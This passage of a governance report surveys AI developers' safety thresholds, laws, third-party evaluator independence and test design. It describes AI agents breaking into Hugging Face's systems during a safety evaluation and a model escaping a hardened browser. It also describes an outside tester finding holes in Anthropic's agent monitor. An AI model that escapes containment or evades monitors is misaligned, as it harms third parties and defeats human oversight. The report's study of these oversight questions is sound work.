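Anthropic does not require a risk to be measurable in OpenAI's sense. It writes that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. The threshold for automated research shows why such tests are hard to specify. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, two such years of progress would fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

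Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether the threshold would be met if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down, so that progress looked steady. Anthropic decided that it would not. One test in OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same risk is whether a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Companies can list the same risk but set quite different thresholds for it, so their lists look more alike than they are.

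Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. OFHEO, by contrast, left the parameters of its mortgage model alone until the companies it regulated collapsed. But a company that can easily revise its rules can also loosen them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the latter alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. That may be right, but its promise is now weaker, which the number of revisions does not show.

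### From company lists to law

According to GovAI, developers' frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks on a comparable scale.

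California's 2025 law defines a catastrophic risk by its size and cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

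New York's legislators passed a slightly different definition in June 2025. It covers at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by one of those weapons or by a model that commits a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's. The table uses the June 2025 text.

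| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | research category | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | no | yes | yes | if unsupervised | if an unsupervised crime |
| Misalignment or loss of control | research categories | yes | yes | yes | yes | if it leads to a crime |
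| Automated AI research | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Manipulation | dropped in 2025 | no | exploratory | yes | no | no |
| Other crimes by an unsupervised model | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Automated research in fields such as energy and robotics | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only risk in every column. All three companies list automated AI research, but none of the legal definitions include it, perhaps because it can lead to other dangers but injures nobody by itself.

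Agreement among the six lists is much weaker evidence that they include the main dangers than it would be if they had been drawn up independently. The people who wrote them read one another's work, and some of the lists turn company practice into law. OpenAI acknowledges that a framework from Meta helped inform its five criteria and that its reports parallel Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind cites both companies. People may also agree because they are looking at the same models.

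In some ways the laws widen the companies' lists. California's minimum of 51 casualties is far below OpenAI's "thousands". European rules have also brought back harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI had removed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, explains how the company meets its legal obligations and includes that risk among the areas it covers. OpenAI therefore assesses the risk for regulators but leaves it out of the framework that it calls the foundation of its own approach.

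A list written into law is harder to change, though. Google DeepMind can add a risk at its yearly review, and signatories to the EU Code must search for new ones. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. The legislature would have to pass another law to add a new kind of catastrophe. Of the AI lists, SB 53's is the most like the mortgage stress test, although OFHEO's rule fixed the equations as well as the kinds of disaster.

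### The cyber threshold in 2026

Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list from the start, well before it was an urgent problem. In April 2025 the company still believed that its best models, even without safeguards, could not pose a severe risk in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in an unreleased model called Astra.

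A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra qualified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so they built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

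Because of the designation, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, monitored all of the model's work as an agent and delayed parts of its development. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI would probably not have accepted the delays and extra computing if it had treated its framework as a fantasy document, in Clarke's sense. It had named the right threat more than two years in advance, and the threshold gave staff a reason to slow down.

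The path to harm was less well covered. That summer, during a safety evaluation of their cyber abilities, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and nobody had released a dangerous model or used one maliciously. At the High level, the 2025 framework required protection against misuse before a model's release, and protection against misalignment for *large-scale* use inside OpenAI. OpenAI had written that a cyber-capable model that could act alone for long periods might get past its sandboxes and monitors. Yet before the incident, the company was not monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. American reactor engineers made a similar mistake when they prepared for a loss of coolant but concentrated on large pipe breaks.

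OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks. On 18 August, it concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. Sixteen days before it released Astra, it still described a revision as future work.

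It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept to its rule about halting development. It stopped some training but continued smaller runs under stricter controls. A defender can say that it specified the new safeguards as it went, as the rule asks, but a critic can answer that the company wrote the rule, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient.

### Public mandates and the money

Governments have given their AI institutes similar priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" has much the same effect as OpenAI's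 "measurable", because staff will find it easier to justify studying a danger they can already show.

A mandate that introduces its named risks with "such as" is less restrictive than named-threat funding. The BioShield law barred officials from spending its reserve on an unlisted disease, whereas "such as" leaves an institute's director some room to address unlisted risks. Determining how much room would require a breakdown of each institute's spending by risk and the rules for moving money between risks, because the mandates alone don't show it.

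Research grants come closer to resembling the US stockpile, though so far the resemblance is partial at most. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals for roughly $40 million of technical safety research in 21 listed areas. In July the British institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Grantmakers can ask for different research the next year without going to a legislature, and neither program creates anything like an anthrax vaccine factory that closes if the orders stop. The slower danger is that researchers may build careers and laboratories around the listed problems and then advise on the next list.

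### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Critics of these lists object that planning for catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination, fraud and emotional dependence on chatbots. The definitions do tend to exclude such harms. Under SB 53, one incident that kills 51 people can count as a catastrophe, but a hundred separate incidents that kill ten people each cannot. OpenAI's last criterion also tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly and could in principle be repaired. When Britain renamed its institute, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

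Developers reply that a framework is only one of their safety policies. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards address many lesser harms. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. There is also a good argument for treating catastrophes separately, because everyday harms push a company to act through complaints, lawsuits and bad publicity, while a disaster that has never happened creates no such pressure until it is too late.

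The reply is convincing about why catastrophes need their own list, but less convincing about how companies treat other risks, because a usage policy seldom includes a threshold that can delay a product. When OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, it kept its rules against political misuse but dropped its commitment to test each major model for the danger and hold back release if the result was bad. That change reduced protection against one risk, but it does not prove that catastrophic risks have taken money or staff away from everyday ones. Proving that would require evidence of what companies spent on each before and after they adopted their frameworks.

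## Who pays AI evaluators and who gives them access

Developers write their own safety frameworks and decide whether their models have crossed a threshold. A *third-party evaluator*, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims, can catch mistakes in those decisions. To do that, it needs money, access to the model, enough time to test it, internal documents and permission to publish. Foundations and governments can supply the money, but the developer controls the rest unless a law gives evaluators a right to it.

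### What the developer controls

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat model access, information about the model and time as separate needs, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and very little of another. At the lowest of their three access levels, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers but learns little else. The middle level adds substantial information about the model and a partial view of its internal calculations, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. At the highest level, evaluators can inspect all the model's internals, retrain it for a test and read comprehensive documentation.

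Better access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of 1,000. An evaluator limited to 500 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). With 5,000 attempts, the chance falls below 1%. Software can make thousands of attempts quickly, so a short deadline probably harms the design of the tests more than it limits the number of attempts. Evaluators then have no time to fix a faulty test. Britain's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

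Developers have promised outside testing only in loose terms. OpenAI's framework offers it for some models "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 25% on having outsiders replicate its evaluations, partly because the company's leadership decides when to ask for outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends them "in appropriate contexts". Developers have some good reasons to keep this discretion, since an evaluator with deep access may learn how to get around a model's safeguards or carry one company's technical secrets to another.

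Developers also have a lot of influence over what the public learns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators usually get non-public access through individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the work. When METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it removed some material before publication. METR's Lucas Sato listed the omissions, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said none of them affected the conclusions. The list helps readers, but they still have to take METR's word that the conclusions were unaffected.

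### 519 evaluations in 75 system cards

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that developers had tested their own models. That leaves about 166, or just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some received money from a developer they helped evaluate.

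The researchers also found that funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. As an example, again with invented numbers, suppose ten evaluators each receive one grant, and each grant is equally likely to come from any of 20 funders. The chance that one of the funders would support five or more evaluators is only about 1 in 800, so random allocation would be a poor explanation if that happened.

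This does not prove that funders influence results. Some foundations are much richer than others, and those interested in AI safety would choose from the same few competent evaluators. The more immediate problem is that several evaluators could lose funding at once if a large funder changed its priorities. Evaluators may also avoid questions that none of the main funders cares about.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. A developer may have commissioned tests it never cited, and an evaluator may have donors it has not named, so the true concentration could be higher or lower. The count also does not measure how thorough each evaluation was.

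A second mapping study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources. Developers' reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas it was declining. This fits the concern that whoever pays for an evaluation decides which questions get attention, although developers may find these effects harder to measure before release.

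### Dependence on money and dependence on access

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price, because a lasting profession needs fair pay. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

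Both policies are defensible. Apollo's rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. METR avoids that pressure but depends on donors. Its policy has another drawback, which Barnes explains on METR's behalf in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. METR needs researchers who can follow the developers' increasingly technical safety arguments, and it has to compete with the developers to hire them.

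An evaluator that refuses payment still needs access. METR receives what it calls significant free tokens, the units in which developers meter model use, and spends them on its own research and engineering as well as on evaluations. In an older statement in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and noted that it had no formal access commitments. METR also has to work to keep developers' trust. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, and at the most restricted end only the researchers directly involved discuss an unreleased model, using a codename.

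A developer can influence an evaluator that it does not pay. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote the findings they like by choosing the evaluators and the results to feature in system cards. He thinks they have sometimes benefited from mildly frightening results, which make a product look powerful. If so, the bias would not always be towards reassurance.

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is well documented, and the mapping study documents some dependence on developers' money. The evidence covers incentives and working conditions, but it does not show that any evaluator softened its findings to keep its access or contract, so that remains a risk. Developers depend only weakly on evaluators for now, because they can usually release a model without any outsider's approval. The European Code of Practice is a partial exception because it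 asks its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and laws that require audits would increase developers' dependence.

### Shared networks and views of risk

Social ties could make evaluators dependent on developers even without a contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' staff. Citing earlier research, it warns that the two groups often share social circles and schools of thought about AI risk, which could create an ideological "monoculture".

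There is some evidence of overlap between AI developers and the organizations that work on evaluating them. Miles Brundage was a policy researcher at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). METR says it prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. METR therefore assesses companies whose safety frameworks follow an approach it helped invent.

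People with the skills to evaluate AI have probably worked at a developer or know people who do, and those who share a worry may have reached it from the same evidence. METR's published mission is to warn about a possible loss of control over AI, so it does not seem inclined to reassure. Shared views are more likely to narrow the range of dangers that evaluators test than to make them lenient about the dangers they do test. This would resemble the case of the nuclear planners Eden describes, who were expert in blast and neglected fire.

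*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes a more radical criticism, that even honest evaluators help developers. It argues that testing reverses the burden of proof, because development continues until somebody outside the company demonstrates a danger. This is true of most current arrangements, but who bears the burden depends on the rules around the test. An evaluator can also judge whether a developer has made an adequate case for safety.

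### How researchers have classified capture

Kalkar and colleagues fear that industry could capture the whole system of independent evaluation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented in June 2026, is the broadest attempt to describe capture in AI policy. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They drew up a list of capture mechanisms from their notes and from research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, then revised it after trying it on real articles.

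The final taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- *Direct influence on policy* includes lobbying, private meetings and political donations.
- *Conflicting involvement* covers people who move between government and industry, officials with a stake in a regulated company, and companies that help write rules without a mandate.
- *Market influence* includes setting standards through consortia or a dominant market position.
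- *Elusion of law* ranges from disregarding or misreading existing laws to bribery and retaliation against whistleblowers.
- *Epistemic and discourse influence* includes funding research, exaggerating a technology's abilities and playing down its harms.

To test the taxonomy, the researchers labelled 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had gathered, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. Disregarding existing laws accounted for 17% of the instances and misinterpreting them for 14%.

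These figures describe news coverage, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The results depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the experts' sample but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Labelling the mechanisms in each article also took judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they initially chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one shared mechanism for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on.

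The taxonomy defines capture more broadly than Carpenter and Moss would accept. For example, it includes breaking copyright law, which does not necessarily steer a regulator. The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist of places to look. None of its 27 mechanisms deals specifically with an evaluator's need for access, although funding research and setting standards come close. Lobbying over audits has begun. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies may legitimately propose laws, but evaluators assess Anthropic, and its bill would determine when their findings could trigger government action.

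### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested a model over an internet connection and never saw the systems around it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two exceptions. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

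The OpenAI investigation was seriously limited because the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even so, outsiders testing a finished model remotely would have learned little about how OpenAI had contained its agents.

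In September the chief executives of both companies committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

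Anthropic's largest arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

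Accenture has financial ties to Anthropic beyond the fee. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture to sell Claude to companies, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic, but the business group could not. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets this standard less well than METR, which does not fully meet it either because it receives free tokens.

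Many of the risks now lie inside the company, in how it monitors its agents and what it lets them access. An outsider who cannot see those systems has to rely on the company's explanations, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before Fukushima. This is a good reason to embed evaluators, despite the complaint that they will get too close to the company. Charnock and colleagues add that on-site evaluators can follow up unexpected findings, and that a developer can protect secrets better in its own offices than when it sends them out.

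Kalkar and colleagues object that embedding evaluators makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. Both sides have a point, since close access helps evaluators understand the company but gives them no power over it. Inspectors also work on site in nuclear plants and banks, but the law provides for their presence, whereas a developer can ask an embedded evaluator to leave.

### The new audit laws and the White House Accord

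Laws passed in 2026 begin to change this. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. But the developer hires and pays the auditor, so this condition presumably rules out only financial ties other than the audit fee. A developer that dislikes one year's audit could look for a more lenient auditor the next.

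California's SB 813, passed in September, creates an official status for *independent verification organisations*, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The state's Government Operations Agency will grant this status to applicants that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. To encourage participation, Connecticut's voluntary pilot lets companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

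The FRONTIER AI Act, which was introduced in Congress in July and has not become law, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September, is voluntary. According to Anthropic, companies pledged under the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues treat the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluations, and warn that it could devalue independent verification.

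The table compares these arrangements. "Presumably" marks a reasonable inference where the terms do not clearly settle the point.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; developers supply free tokens | presumably Anthropic, by ending access |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, for METR's part | presumably OpenAI, by ending access |
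| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Accenture also invests its own money | presumably Anthropic, under the contract |
| Illinois SB 315 | the developer | presumably the developer | presumably the developer, at least between annual audits |
| California SB 813 | any developer that wants an evaluation; the state decides who qualifies | presumably the developer | presumably the developer |
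| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | presumably the developer, from licensed organisations | presumably the developer | presumably the developer; the department controls licences |
| White House Accord | the company | presumably the company | presumably the company |

In every row, the developer seems to choose its evaluator and to be able to drop it. California's main power, and the Commerce Department's under the federal bill, is to decide which organisations may enter the market.

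### Four proposed safeguards

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

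Such labels would stop a developer from presenting a short test as a full audit. On this kind of scale, the Japanese regulator's review at Hamaoka would have ranked low, however many years it took, because the regulator relied on the company's own simulations. But labels would not change the evaluator's incentives.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. Kalkar and colleagues would make the fee compulsory and have a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. They point to the credit rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another.

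Suppose three competent, honest auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If an administrator assigns one of them, the model gets through 20% of the time. If the developer can try all three and publish only a favourable report, it gets through 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is only a partial precedent for an AI fund that assigns evaluators. American public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board, which inspects their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. An AI fund that assigned evaluators would go further. It would also make every evaluator dependent on one administrator, whereas the mapping study calls for a wider range of funders. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this dependence by reserving money for new entrants and for repeat tests that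 neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Even a well-designed fund could not force a developer to give evaluators access to its systems.

Licensing can exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence encourages the rest to be careful. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. But regulators would be licensing people to apply methods that nobody has fully validated. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest starting with what an agency can check now, such as expertise and quality control, and adding requirements as the science improves. Licensing does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed evaluator, so it works best when someone else chooses.

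Rights to publish would be easier to introduce. FAR.AI, a research organisation that does some paid work for developers, states in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts restricting its right to publish. It may withhold a finding to prevent clear safety harms, but not to spare a company competitive harm. AVERI has gone further by taking no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An established evaluator with other income can insist on such terms, but a new one that needs its first contract may not be able to.

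Charnock and colleagues propose similar terms for every embedded assessment. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, and the developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any removal affected the conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if other measures failed.

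Kalkar and colleagues would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and would send disputes over access to binding arbitration. A published finding of "insufficient evidence" could embarrass a developer nearly as much as a bad result, which would discourage it from withholding documents.

Few of these proposals protect an evaluator from dismissal. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, offers one model. Meta paid an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years. The board still needs Meta to add money to the trust, but no one can end a member's contract unless a separate group of trustees agrees. Illinois legislators could add a similar protection for auditors before the first audits begin in 2028.

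## What AI tests measure and what happens to unexpected results

Even an evaluator whom no developer could dismiss would have to decide what to test. Anyone testing a model for a dangerous ability has to imagine an attacker, choose a task to stand in for the attack and pick a setting, and each choice affects the score.

### From an imagined attacker to a score

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice trying to make a known weapon. Researchers can't ask novices to make one, so they need a substitute task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a harmless virus to test whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. It is the largest public trial of this kind.

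The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

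Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the work and led at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

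This result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. The trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The result also depends on the attacker, task and setting the researchers chose. The last column of the table is a judgement about how each choice probably affects the result.

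| Choice | What the trial assumed | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | a beginner working alone | shows little about help to trained people or teams |
| Skill with AI | four hours of training | understates what practised users could get from a model |
| Task | separate, simplified steps | overstates the chance of finishing a whole project |
| Setting | a fully equipped laboratory with materials in stock | overstates success by leaving out the work of setting one up |
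| Time | four hours a day for eight weeks, no study at home | understates what a patient attacker could learn |
| Model | mid-2025 models without filters | overstates help from filtered products of that time, understates help from newer models |

Several of these choices affect both groups, so they distort each group's success rate more than the difference between the groups. But they can distort the difference too. If AI helps most with planning a project and finding supplies, a trial that provides the laboratory will miss much of the benefit.

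Developers more often use sets of questions, which are far quicker to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose about three and a half times. On one virology test the advantage disappeared, and novices with AI scored 0.53 while those without scored 0.58. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this made the test one of reading rather than finding information.

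The two studies used different people and designs, so their results aren't directly comparable. But both were designed around an untrained attacker, and AI appeared to help far more with answering questions than with lab work. A developer who looked only at the question-answering results would think a model was much closer to the threshold.

Somebody then has to decide whether the help is "meaningful". Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts, and OpenAI's wording contains no number. The answer depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial can measure. Suppose there were 1,000 attempts a year and one in 10,000 succeeded (both numbers are invented). On average, one attack would succeed every ten years. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that would become one about every seven years. Whether that increase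 is meaningful depends on how much risk is acceptable, and biologists have no special authority to decide that.

Careful tests of physical skills also take so long that their results will nearly always apply to models people have stopped using. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. They warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for the most advanced models, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

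### Crisis exercises

Exercises test institutions rather than models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two on AI in 2024. In June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a security incident involving an AI system, and in September participants dealt with a similar one in financial services. The agency then wrote a guide to sharing information about such incidents. This was a sensible start, but both scenarios were variations on the kind of cyber incident the agency already knew well.

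OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes steps for detecting, triaging, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. It is harder to establish on paper whether the people who receive such a report know what to do with it. In September 2026, Australian officials found out whether they knew, without having had a drill.

### When a test wears out

A test that once separated strong models from weak ones can stop doing so. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the usefulness of a single question as

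d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have trained towards it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c. As models improve, c rises above θ and the question loses its value. The validity of the whole test is the sum over its questions, and if validity halves, the variance of the noise in the scores quadruples. This is a theoretical model, but it matches what has happened to many tests. Models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its release.

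Suppose a test has 500 questions and every leading model solves the easiest 450. A model that solves 20 of the other 50 scores 94%, and one that solves 30 scores 96%. The second model solves 1.5 times as many of the questions that still distinguish the leading models, but its score is only two percentage points higher.

In February 2026, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems it had released as a test less than two years earlier. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the test had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions.

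OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire the coding test. Developers use coding tests to show that their models are better than their rivals', so a test on which every model scores highly is of no use to them. They have less commercial reason to replace a test of dangerous abilities when models score highly on it, since a harder test costs money and may delay a release. Esposito and Zhang expect private companies to invest too little in good tests because most of the benefit goes to other people.

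Harder tests can be expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder cybersecurity test that would require serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty of them, the number in OpenAI's second test of Astra, would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI avoided this expense by using flaws that others had recently disclosed, but such a test starts to become outdated as soon as models train on the disclosures.

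### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the idea.

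To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a text of N words and record the probability pᵢ that it gave to each word before seeing it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

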